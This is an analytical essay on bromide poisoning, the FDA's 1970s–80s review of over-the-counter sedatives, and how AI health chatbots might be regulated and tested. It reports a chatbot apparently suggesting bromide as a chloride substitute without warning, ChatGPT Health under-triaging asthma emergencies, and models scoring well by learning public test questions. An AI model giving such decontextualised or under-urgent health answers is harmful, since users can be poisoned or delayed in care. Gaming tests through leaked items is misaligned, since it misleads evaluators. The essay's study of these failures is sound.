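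Salt intake affects how fast the body clears bromide as much as the kidneys do, because bromide and chloride compete to be reabsorbed into the blood. A person who eats more chloride excretes more bromide. In rats, bromide's half-life was 2.5 days on a high-chloride diet, 3.5 days on a normal one and 25 days on one with very little chloride. Bromide was also about ten times as toxic on the low-chloride diet as on the normal one. The size of the effect may differ in people, but doctors use it to treat bromide poisoning by giving salt water through a drip.

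### How common was bromism?

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), the report on the man who consulted ChatGPT, states that bromism was thought to have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. Packer gives a range of 1 to 10% and warns that well-documented figures are hard to find. Neither article gives the number of patients tested or names the hospitals.

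"Up to 8%" is a maximum, so it can't serve as a national average. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* later omitted "up to", stating that bromide "accounted for 8%" of admissions to psychiatric hospitals.

Even a careful count would be hard to interpret. Doctors and patients used bromides to treat agitation, so a patient with bromide in the blood might have been mentally ill before taking any. The most useful sign of bromism was that the symptoms disappeared along with the bromide and didn't return, but confirming this could take weeks. Hospitals that didn't test for bromide would also have missed cases. Doctors kept publishing cases, so bromism was clearly a familiar problem, but its share of admissions could be anywhere in Packer's tenfold range.

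### Fifty years of warnings

Doctors noticed bromide poisoning in the 19th century. In 1927 a doctor named Wuth drew attention to it again, writing that unless doctors took account of how much salt each patient ate, it was "merely a matter of luck" whether bromide helped or poisoned the patient. The FDA later cited articles such as "The Continuing Hazard of Bromide Intoxication" (1951), "Bromism, a Menace" (1959) and "The Bromide Hazard" (1965).

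The warnings continued into the 1970s. *Bromide Abuse* (McDanal, 1974) described eight patients, seven of whom also abused alcohol, and called for stricter control of the drugs. Eight cases can't show how widespread the problem was, and heavy drinkers are not typical customers, but there was little better evidence. Anthony Kales, a sleep researcher, told the Senate in 1975 that users of nonprescription drugs were likely to report only the most severe effects. They might not realise that a milder effect came from the drug.

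Kales was speaking at hearings on mood-altering drugs that Senator Gaylord Nelson's subcommittee held in 1969, 1971, 1975 and 1977. Witnesses warned that bromides accumulate in the body. Nelson repeatedly asked why OTC sedatives were on sale when nobody could cite scientific proof that they worked. The hearings put pressure on the FDA, but bromides were a small part of the discussion, which mostly concerned advertising, prescription tranquillisers and whether Americans relied too much on pills.

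Some witnesses defended OTC sleep aids. Louis Lasagna argued in a written statement that people who insist on taking something for a bad night are better off with a mild OTC product than an addictive prescription drug, even if the mild one works only as a placebo. This argument is reasonable for a harmless product but poor for bromides, which could poison a customer who took more in the hope of a stronger effect.

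### From the panel report to the final rules

The FDA's expert panel on sedatives, sleep aids and stimulants, chaired by the psychiatrist Karl Rickels, reviewed the safety and effectiveness of bromides. In its report, published on December 8, 1975, the panel found them unsuitable as sedatives or sleep aids because a single dose had no effect and continued use carried a high risk of poisoning.

In June 1978 the FDA agreed and proposed to reject bromides by putting them in category II. It concluded that they should not be sold without a prescription for any condition. A commenter had asked for their immediate removal, arguing that customers might not know they were risking their lives. The FDA replied that bromides were safe but ineffective at the doses then on sale, and became unsafe only at the higher doses needed for them to work. It therefore refused to act before the review was finished.

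This was a weak reason to wait. A 1977 pharmacists' handbook, quoted by Forbes, reported research suggesting that the highest recommended OTC dose could poison an average adult in about eight days. The handbook and the FDA may have meant different things by poisoning, since the level at which people fell ill varied so much. But the FDA wrote that small changes in salt intake or kidney function could lead to severe poisoning. Witnesses at the hearings had also suspected that people took too much of these OTC sedatives and sleep aids because the recommended dose did so little, in which case even a safe recommended dose would not have kept them safe.

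The panel had put daytime sedatives as a class in category III for lack of evidence. The FDA was stricter and moved them to category II, partly because it could not identify a group of people who needed such a product. The panel had had similar doubts, and in its minutes it compared using a drug for "simple tension" to using one for annoyance or sadness.

The FDA's final order of June 22, 1979 covers any over-the-counter product sold as a daytime sedative, whether it contains bromides, antihistamines or scopolamine. *Drug products marketed as over-the-counter (OTC) daytime sedatives* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) lists claims that makers had used, including "gently soothe away the tension" and "helps you work relaxed". The FDA found that no ingredient was generally recognised as safe and effective for this use. From December 24, 1979, companies needed FDA approval for each daytime sedative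 they wanted to sell over the counter.

Sleep aids took much longer, although the FDA had dealt with them in the same 1975 and 1978 documents:

| Step | Daytime sedatives | Sleep aids |
|---|---|---|
| Panel report published | December 8, 1975 | December 8, 1975 |
| FDA's proposal | June 13, 1978 | June 13, 1978 |
| Final rule | June 22, 1979 | February 14, 1989 |

Abolishing a class of drugs is simpler than regulating one. To abolish daytime sedatives, the FDA did not have to set doses, write labels or wait for new studies. For nighttime sleep aids, it accepted that occasional sleeplessness was a valid reason to take an OTC drug, so it had to decide which ingredients could stay. In 1978 it wanted more trials of several antihistamines. It let companies sell one of them, diphenhydramine, as a sleep aid in 1982, but the final rule took another seven years. Bromides had no realistic prospect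 of acceptance after 1978, but the FDA took almost 11 more years to issue the rule that formally settled the matter. These dates come from the FDA's *Rulemaking History for OTC Daytime Sedative Drug Products* and *Rulemaking History for OTC Nighttime Sleep-Aid Drug Products*.

### Makers had already dropped bromides

The 1979 order seems to have removed few bromide products, if any. According to Forbes's summary, which went to Senator Nelson that March, makers no longer used bromides in OTC sedatives or sleep aids. Consumers would therefore have been protected before the final order.

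Other evidence fits this. Bromo-Seltzer dropped its bromide in 1975, according to Packer. In its 1978 proposal, the FDA noted that the maker of a product sold both for sleep and for daytime calm had reformulated it without bromide. The FDA did not name the product, but it may well have been Miles Nervine, since the panel's files contained a study of Nervine tablets and capsules. The FDA could have missed a few small brands, because it had no complete list of OTC products.

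The companies' reasons are harder to establish. The FDA had asked for evidence on these drugs in August 1972, so makers had three years' notice that experts would examine bromides. They also had little chance of producing a good study of a drug that takes a week to work. But bromides were already going out of fashion. Ban writes that by the late 1960s doctors had almost stopped using them except for seizures in children. The review probably hastened the end of a declining ingredient, mainly because the FDA had announced it in advance.

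The claim by Eichenberger and colleagues that bromism declined dramatically when the FDA eliminated bromides between 1975 and 1989 is hard to accept without qualification. Barbiturates and tranquillisers had been replacing bromides for decades by then, and the manufacturers of the biggest products had changed their formulas before any rule was final. Without yearly counts of cases, nobody can work out how much of the decline was due to the FDA.

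The rule was still worth having because it stopped anyone from bringing bromide sedatives back, which was a real possibility. *Bromism Recent Perspectives*, a medical article, describes how bromureides, organic compounds containing bromine, became a major health hazard in England and Australia when they were introduced on a large scale, and it urges American doctors to discourage their sale. In the United States, a company would have needed FDA approval to sell a bromureide as a daytime sedative. The rule was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

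### The man who replaced his salt

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department in Seattle because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. His physical examination was normal, but his blood test results were highly unusual.

The patient's chloride was 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal maximum of 108. Doctors often check such results by calculating the anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate. It is normally positive because blood contains other negatively charged substances that the calculation leaves out. His was 141 − 126 − 36, or −21, which was so far below zero that it suggested the chloride reading was wrong. Bromide can register as chloride in the laboratory's test. After the doctors had ruled out other explanations with the help of poison control, bromism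 was the most likely diagnosis.

The man was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there. He tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. Doctors gave him intravenous fluids and risperidone, an antipsychotic.

As he improved, he could explain what had happened. He had been reading about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only on reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He had also noticed acne, tiredness, insomnia and slight clumsiness, all of which fit bromism.

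His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre; the top of the normal range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital, came off risperidone before he left, and was still well two weeks later.

Eichenberger and colleagues don't report how much sodium bromide he ate, but the volunteer studies allow a rough estimate. On a normal diet, a 70 kg man would need about 2 to 4 g a day to reach 1,700 mg per litre, which is less than the amount of salt most people eat. This man probably needed less, because he had stopped eating chloride, which helps the kidneys get rid of bromide. If that doubled the bromide's half-life in his body from 12 to 24 days, he would have been carrying about 32 daily doses after three months instead of 17. His plan was especially dangerous because he was adding bromide and cutting out chloride at the same time. The hospital gave him sodium chloride through a drip.

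Bromide may not have been the only cause of the Seattle man's psychosis. In an experiment published in 1944, Jellinek and colleagues gave 78 healthy people enough sodium bromide to reach levels of 1,200 to 2,000 mg per litre, and saw mostly drowsiness and poorer concentration. They suspected that something else was also involved when patients became psychotic at levels below 2,000 mg per litre. The Seattle man was short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate after a very restrictive diet. Packer thinks the man's habit of distilling his own water should make a psychiatrist ask about earlier paranoia. His bromide level may also have been higher before treatment, since the case report doesn't say when the hospital took the sample. Still, he recovered as the bromide left his body and remained well without medication, which is good evidence that bromide was the main cause.

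### What ChatGPT told him

The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so what he asked and what it answered are known only from his own account, which he gave while recovering from psychosis. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He remembered reading that chloride can be swapped with bromide, but his doctors think the answer probably referred to another purpose, such as cleaning. ChatGPT may have told him to eat sodium bromide, or he may have asked a general chemistry question and drawn his own conclusion.

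The doctors themselves asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The response included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors presume that a medical professional would have asked.

The doctors' test makes the man's account believable, but it can't establish what he read, because the chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next and the doctors describe only one. The question they report didn't mention food, and the answer was correct as chemistry, since bromide does replace chloride in some products. The failure would be much more serious if the chatbot had been told that the user meant to eat the substance. Version 3.5 is several generations old, so the test reveals little about what the chatbot would tell users today.

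Press reports have left out much of this doubt. The *Diagnostic dilemma* article states as fact that the chatbot suggested he replace sodium chloride with sodium bromide. It also says the doctors asked the chatbot how to remove chloride from the diet, which would make its answer look far worse, but the case report contains no such question.

OpenAI did not dispute the case when a reporter asked about it. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and added that OpenAI trains its products to encourage people to seek professional advice. Reading the terms would have been little help to this man, because he wasn't ill or trying to treat anything and had no reason to think they applied to a question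 about salt.

### What the ban left in place

The FDA's rule applies to products that companies offer as sedatives, so it never covered sodium bromide sold for hot tubs. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* mentions that vets also give the chemical to dogs with epilepsy, but wrongly calls it a controlled substance. The man in the article could buy it online without a prescription and without being asked what it was for.

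Bromide also remains in some products that people swallow. Packer lists an illegal teething remedy from the Dominican Republic and dextromethorphan, a cough suppressant that makers combine with bromide. Doctors have traced other cases of bromide poisoning to supplements bought online, to Dead Sea bath salt that someone ate, and to drinking two to four litres a day of cola containing a brominated oil. These cases are rare, and most of the products involved are not sedatives.

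The information stayed in print too. A regulator can make a company stop selling Nervine, but chemistry books still explain that bromide behaves much like chloride, as they should. A language model is likely to learn this fact in training, along with the medical warnings, since doctors published so many. If the man's account is right, ChatGPT gave him the chemistry without the warnings. Removing bromide sedatives from shops could not have prevented that, because he never tried to buy a sedative.

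The disappearance of bromides may have made his mistake harder to notice. When Nervine was a household name, many doctors would have suspected bromide in a confused patient with a rash. Eichenberger and colleagues wrote up the case partly because awareness of bromism has faded. They needed advice from poison control even though they had a chloride result that suggested bromism. The patient had gone three months without connecting his symptoms to the bromide he was putting on his food.

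Product bans work well when a harmful use depends on someone selling a product for it, but they can't stop a person from learning about an ordinary chemical and finding a new way to misuse it. A company that offers AI health advice therefore can't assume that people can no longer get a substance just because regulators removed it from medicines. One case is enough to establish this, but it can't show how often chatbots give dangerous advice about chemicals or whether they prevent more poisonings than they cause.

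### Could a search engine or a book have misled him?

Defenders of AI can fairly reply that people poisoned themselves on bad information long before chatbots, as readers of the mushroom encyclopedia did. An old medical book might have recommended bromide, and a chemistry textbook could have given this man the same idea ChatGPT did. Packer argues more broadly that ordinary human mistakes can do just as much harm as AI but attract fewer headlines, and her own Bromo-Seltzer case did not involve a computer.

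The case report can't refute this, because it has no comparison to show what the man would have done without ChatGPT. He was already so determined to remove chloride from his diet that he might have kept looking until he found a substitute.

There is some evidence on the other side. By his own account, the man had read about salt and found only advice on sodium, and the suggestion of bromide came after he consulted the chatbot. This isn't conclusive, because he may not have put the same question to a search engine. But a search result usually comes with some sign of its purpose. If he had found sodium bromide on a page about hot tubs, the pictures and surrounding text would have made it obvious that the page wasn't about food. A chatbot can take the same fact out of that setting and present it as a direct answer to the user's question. Eichenberger and colleagues call this "decontextualized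 information", and it is their most persuasive criticism. It now also applies to search engines when people read the AI summary and skip the pages below it.

A chatbot can ask people why they want information, which a book can't do and a traditional search engine doesn't. If ChatGPT had asked this man what he wanted to replace chloride in, his answer would probably have shown whether he was asking about cleaning or planning to eat bromide every day. He might have lied, or ignored the warning that followed. But he seems to have been trying to protect his health, and most people with that aim would stop if they learned that bromide could make them psychotic.

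## What a category review of AI health answers would require

A regulator could require every chatbot to ask why a user wants a salt substitute before suggesting one. A set of such rules, one for each kind of health question, would be the nearest AI equivalent to the OTC Drug Review. The FDA could manage that review because a huge number of products shared a few hundred active ingredients. AI answers have no equivalent of active ingredients, so the regulator would first have to decide what to judge instead.

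### Model, product or question

The foundation model is the obvious candidate for the equivalent of an active ingredient. A few companies make the leading models, and many health products run on them, much as many painkillers contain aspirin.

But one model can behave very differently in two products. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that performance also depends on the developer's instructions to the model, the documents it looks up, its safety filters and its interface. The drug panels also judged each ingredient for a particular use. Calling a model "safe for health advice" would be like calling a chemical safe without naming a dose or an illness. The verdict also wouldn't last, because developers intend foundation models to change rapidly, as the FDA told its advisers.

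In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA prefers to evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). That is the right thing to test, because it is what people use. But a whole system of rules based on such evaluations would have the same drawback as ordinary drug approval. Each decision covers one product, and a major update can make that decision obsolete.

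The third candidate is the type of health question, which comes closest to a monograph. A standard for answering "How much acetaminophen can I take?" would bind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a start-up's app equally. It would also still apply after every model update, because the safe dose of acetaminophen doesn't depend on the software.

A drug company that puts the right amount of an accepted ingredient into a tablet has done most of what the monograph requires. An AI company can train and instruct its model to give the right answers but can't guarantee them, so it has to test the product to find out how often the answers comply. The regulator would therefore write the standards by question, and each company would test its own product against them.

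Many questions could do without a standard, at least at first. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists low-stakes uses where chatbots can help, such as translating medical jargon and preparing questions for a doctor's visit. A regulator with limited staff should start with questions where a wrong answer can quickly put someone in hospital.

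### A draft standard for replacing salt

Salt is a good example because questions about it sound harmless. Many salt substitutes contain potassium chloride. In a trial in 600 Chinese villages, reported in 2021, about 21,000 people at high risk of stroke used either ordinary salt or a mixture that was one quarter potassium chloride. The stroke rate was 14% lower among those who used the mixture. Since 2025 the World Health Organization has conditionally recommended such substitutes for most adults.

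The danger is that potassium can build up in people with weak kidneys and disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally. Several common blood-pressure drugs, including lisinopril, losartan and spironolactone, also make the body hold on to potassium. A standard would have to separate the people who would benefit from those who could be harmed. A first draft might look like this:

| Part | Draft rule |
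|---|---|
| Scope | Adults who want to replace table salt in their food. Questions about pools, cleaning and food for babies fall outside it. |
| Facts to ask for | What the substitute is for, any kidney disease, heart failure or diabetes, and all medicines, especially blood-pressure drugs, potassium supplements and lithium |
| Acceptable answers | Herbs, spices, lemon juice or vinegar for almost anyone. A potassium-based substitute sold as food, for people with none of the listed risks. |
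| Warnings | Potassium-based substitutes can be dangerous with kidney disease or some blood-pressure drugs. People who take lithium should ask their doctor before cutting down on salt. |
| Forbidden suggestions | Any chemical not sold as food, including sodium bromide. A diet without chloride. A potassium-based substitute for someone who has mentioned one of the risks, unless their doctor has agreed to it. |
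| Signs that require urgent care | Fainting, an irregular heartbeat, severe weakness, new confusion or hallucinations. The person should take the container to the hospital. |

Lithium is on the list because suddenly eating less salt can raise blood lithium to a poisonous level. American companies sold lithium chloride to heart patients as a salt substitute in the late 1940s, until several people died in 1949.

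The question about kidneys could miss most users who have kidney disease. About one in seven American adults has chronic kidney disease, and as many as nine in ten of them don't know it, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They would truthfully tell the chatbot that they knew of no problem. Most of them have mild disease, so the risk for each is probably small. If the chatbot asked everyone about a recent kidney test, many users might need a medical appointment before they could get an answer about seasoning. One compromise would be to ask only users with diabetes or high blood pressure, the main causes of kidney disease.

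When users won't answer its questions, the chatbot could still suggest herbs and lemon juice and explain why it hasn't recommended a potassium product. This would be much more helpful than refusing.

An expert panel could sort the possible answers to a question about replacing table salt into the three categories of the old drug review. Herbs would go in category I and bromide in category II. A potassium-based substitute for someone with mild kidney disease might go in category III, since trials have largely excluded such patients. Unlike a drug monograph, the standard should leave the exact wording to the company, because a chatbot has to fit its answer to the conversation.

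This standard might have protected the man in Seattle, but only if the software had applied it in his case. A test of the standard would have to include questions like the one his doctors tried, which did not mention food or salt.

### Thirty thousand conversations

Suppose the regulator wants forbidden suggestions to appear in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations about salt. If the true failure rate is p, and the test conversations are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

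(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. That is 3 times 10,000, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The company would need about 47,000 conversations if the plan allowed one failure, and about 63,000 if it allowed two. It has to fix the number of conversations in advance, or it could keep testing until the result looked good.

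A product that barely met the standard would almost always fail this test. A product with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, would still have only a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. A product would need a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to pass about three times in four.

Generating 30,000 conversations is easy, but reading them at two minutes each would take a doctor 1,000 hours. That would cover only one type of question and one version of one product. With 50 standards and a new model every few months, doctors could not do all the reading.

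A second AI model could grade most of the answers. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper leaves room for AI graders that are independent of both the company and the model's developer. Innolitics, which sells this kind of work, suggests checking the grader against a sample that people have graded. If the grader caught 90% of dangerous answers, the required number of answers would rise only to about 33,333. Establishing that 90% rate would be harder, because doctors would need to test the grader on a large collection of dangerous answers, and a good product produces few of them.

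The assumption most likely to fail is that the test conversations are independent. Asking the same question 30,000 times measures the risk of that question very precisely but reveals little about the others. The test conversations should resemble a random sample of what real people type, including the spelling mistakes and missing facts. Even then, the average failure rate could hide a group at high risk. If 15% of the simulated users had kidney disease, only 4,500 conversations would involve them, and even if none of those failed, the test would show only that the group's failure rate was below 1 in 1,500.

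Some rules need less testing than this, just as some messages on a drug label do. If a chatbot fails to mention lemon juice, nobody gets hurt, so the regulator could accept a failure rate of 5%, which takes only 60 conversations to show. For dangerous failures, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough. If people had a million conversations about salt each week, that rate would allow up to a hundred forbidden suggestions a week, though many users would ignore them.

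### The test of ChatGPT Health

The best-known independent test of a consumer health chatbot is much smaller. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the service between January 9 and 11, within days of its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood tests. For each of these 60 cases, they varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether someone had offered false reassurance or a false alarm. This gave 16 combinations per case and 960 responses. For each response, ChatGPT had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

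The result that attracted most attention was that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 52% of emergencies, *Nature Medicine* reported. That is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 came from two scenarios: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. A separate check used four textbook emergencies. The detailed results are much more informative than the percentage:

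| Emergency | Responses | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

Across all six scenarios, the rate would be 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The asthma failure is still serious. The model detected the patient's rising carbon dioxide, a sign of failing breathing, but discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

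Of the people who could have stayed at home, the service sent 65% to a doctor and none to the emergency department. Race and sex made no significant difference, but the study was too small to rule out a difference.

A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) called the design rigorous but thought the errors at both extremes probably reflected the mix of cases in the model's training data. That would explain the failures but wouldn't make them less dangerous. A bigger limitation is that the service had to choose one level. In an ordinary chat, it might have advised seeing a doctor tomorrow but going to hospital tonight if the breathing got worse, which is safer than a single letter. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this, but also argue that real users would do worse because people leave out symptoms, as the experiments with members of the public found. Three of the study's own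 physicians decided the right answers, though they worked independently and agreed closely.

The test used a small version of GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so its failure rates shouldn't be applied to today's ChatGPT. The researchers have published all their cases, which makes the test easy to repeat on a newer model, but that model's training data may include the published cases.

A smaller test from November 2025 had a much better result. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's health advice line. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to the emergency department, while the NHS checker offered a patient with a sudden eye emergency a call from a nurse. But five correct answers are weak evidence, because a chatbot that missed 45% of emergencies would still get all five right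 about one time in twenty.

### HealthBench

HealthBench is much broader. Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released the benchmark in May 2025, with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria written by 262 doctors who had practised across 60 countries. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergencies and asking for missing context. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points, and an AI grader checks which criteria an answer meets.

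At release, OpenAI's best model, o3, scored 60%, while the older GPT-4o scored 32%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 scored 46% that August. OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

An answer that earns all 40 available points and then loses ten for a dangerous suggestion gets 75%, which would be an excellent result, so the score doesn't show what share of answers are safe. For a standard that forbids certain suggestions, the worst answers matter more than the average. OpenAI also measured the worst answers by taking the lowest-scoring of 16 answers to each question, and o3's score fell by about a third.

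HealthBench tests whether models recognise emergencies, and OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside it, but ChatGPT Health still underrated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses. A broad benchmark can easily miss a failure this specific, which is a reason to set separate standards for particular types of question.

### Competency, as for a doctor

The FDA's discussion paper proposes a way to test AI devices based on how doctors qualify. Examiners test a medical student on a sample of important skills, rather than on every patient the student might meet, and then watch the student at work. The FDA calls the equivalent steps for AI devices benchmarking and clinical confirmation.

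**Benchmarking** means running a large number of reusable tests on the finished product, without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements. Some concern safety, such as recognising an emergency in time and admitting uncertainty. Others concern clinical skill, such as asking the right follow-up questions and adjusting a dose to the patient's kidneys. The rest test whether the product still performs well when users phrase things differently or come from different groups, and how it behaves if it can take actions. Refusing too often also counts as a failure.

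Clinical confirmation checks whether the product works in realistic conditions. The simplest method is for the company to run it on past patients' questions. The company can also run it alongside real care without showing its answers, have actors play patients, or ask doctors to judge its answers in real cases. The most demanding method, which not every product would need, is a study that follows patients from the start of their care.

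The paper leaves open what the product has to beat. It could be a panel of doctors, a typical doctor, or the care people would get without the device, which might be none. For consumer chatbots, this choice may matter more than the method, because a product slightly worse than a doctor could still greatly help someone who can't see one.

Lenz thinks the two steps are mostly new names for what device makers already do. More importantly, she points out that the paper doesn't explain how companies should work out what counts as passing. A monograph could supply that. Companies can't test for "clinical proficiency" until someone breaks it down into specific requirements, such as "asks about kidney disease before suggesting a potassium-based substitute."

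The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects to judging general competency and wants tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. Its examples, such as gathering information and recognising when a patient needs more urgent care, apply to all subjects. Such tests would fit well with standards for particular questions, because the same skill can be adequate for a question about salt and inadequate for one about asthma. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between risk levels would tempt companies to design around them. Standards for particular questions would have the same problem if a company could escape one by calling its salt advice a recipe.

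Other comments address who should be responsible for safety and performance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups of healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible because they think those companies are best able to evaluate their own tools. Providers have an interest in avoiding blame, but they are clearly right about consumer chatbots, since usually no doctor is involved. The American Medical Association has called for oversight based on risk. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients and device companies also filed comments.

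Since the paper covers only devices, Congress might have to act before the FDA could impose question standards on ChatGPT.

### Confidential files on foundation models

A start-up that builds a health app on another company's model often can't find out how the developer trained it. Hall Render notes that the developer may also control which questions the model refuses and when a new version replaces the old one. The FDA is therefore considering a voluntary file for each foundation model. The developer would send the agency confidential information, and companies building on the model could refer to that information in their own applications with the developer's permission.

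The FDA already accepts files like this for parts of drugs. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) draws a comparison to a company that makes gel capsules and doesn't want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies it supplies. The FDA can read the recipe, but the drug companies can't. The comparison also fits the argument about ingredients, because a capsule is an inactive part of the drug, and knowing everything about it would not show that the medicine inside works.

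In the same way, a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the app's maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The details the FDA would like include the origin of the training data, known failures on health questions, and a promise to announce updates. That promise may be the most useful for question standards, because the app's maker would know when to repeat its tests. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is also asking how companies should detect changes that a model's developer makes on its own.

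The main weakness is that the files are voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything. The files would also add little for the most popular chatbots. OpenAI and Google make both the model and the product, so neither needs another company's confidential information.

### Questions nobody expected

A regulator will never finish writing standards for every health question, because people can ask a chatbot anything, whereas drug companies sold a finite number of products. The FDA has acknowledged in a paper that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing.

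A category review doesn't have to be finished for its standards to be worthwhile. If a modest number of question types account for most of the serious harm, standards for those types would prevent a lot of it. AI companies could check this in their logs by counting how often people ask about each subject and how often the answers are dangerous.

The objection is more convincing for strange questions. Before the Seattle case, few experts would have put "replacing chloride" on a list of dangerous topics. In addition to the monographs, the old drug review had general conditions that applied to every OTC drug, and AI would need similar rules. One might forbid a chatbot from suggesting that anyone swallow a substance unless it is sold for people to eat or take as medicine. That rule would have covered bromide without anyone having to predict the question.

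Context is a harder problem. In the ChatGPT Health study, a 27-year-old wrote about having thoughts of taking a lot of pills. When the message contained only that history, the service displayed a crisis line banner in all 16 conversations. When it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger, the banner appeared in none. In cases where two levels of urgency were reasonable, the advice shifted in 13% of responses when the message included false reassurance or a false alarm, compared with 3% when it did not.

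Testing every combination of facts about a user quickly becomes impractical. Six yes-or-no facts produce 64 combinations, and 30,000 conversations for each would total about 1.9 million. A sensible test would concentrate on the combinations that change the right answer, and add irrelevant details at random to see whether the advice changes when it shouldn't. This would still miss some failures, particularly in long conversations where a user mentions a kidney problem early and asks about salt an hour later.

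### Who decides what is right

Medical advice changes. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties at increased risk of heart disease. In 2022 it made taking aspirin an individual decision for that age group and advised people aged 60 and over not to start. A chatbot standard based on the 2016 recommendation would have required outdated advice from 2022 until someone revised it.

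Politics can also change official advice. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that it was built with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines. On the day of the launch, Kennedy called AI a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

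In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), an infectious disease specialist, asked the chatbot 37 questions for CBS News about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. A test of this size can expose errors but can't establish a low error rate, because even a perfect score would have been compatible with one wrong answer in 13.

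The bigger problem with relying on official sources is that they can be wrong at the same time. In November 2025 the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, although large studies have found no link. A chatbot restricted to such pages can mislead people even when it repeats them accurately.

Political pressure can also reach the chatbot directly. Legum writes that America.gov was censored within hours of its launch. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got an answer about the 2020 election while others got a refusal. Some of the inconsistency could be chance, since chatbots' answers vary anyway. But the free-speech objection to regulation is strongest here, because a government that can require chatbots to give correct medical answers could also require politically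 convenient ones.

Relying on outside experts and published research, as the drug review did, would protect somewhat against this, but a determined administration could still choose friendly experts. A regulator could reduce the danger by starting with questions on which medical bodies around the world agree, such as the maximum dose of acetaminophen. For disputed questions, the standard could require the chatbot to mention the disagreement and let it say which side has the better evidence.

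### Keeping the standards current

A standard could also prevent a chatbot from giving more accurate advice than the standard contains. If regulators moved as slowly as they have on phenylephrine, several generations of AI models would be released and replaced before they corrected a mistake in the standard's advice on salt.

Drug companies have always been able to apply for individual approval when their product doesn't fit a monograph. A similar route for AI companies would work better than an expiry date, which would force the regulator to review each standard but might let good ones lapse if the agency was slow. An AI company that wanted to depart from a standard could publish its evidence and notify the regulator, then give the new answer unless the regulator objected within, say, 30 days. If the change only added a warning, the company could make it immediately.

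The test questions would need to change more often than the standards. If the questions are public, models can learn the answers in training, which raises their scores without improving their advice. The FDA is asking whether independent organisations could keep hidden sets of questions, according to Wilson Sonsini. A company would find it hard to dispute a result based on questions it can't see, so the organisation could release each set after using it and write a new one. Driving tests work similarly, with published rules and questions that drivers don't see in advance.

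## Monitoring and removal after release

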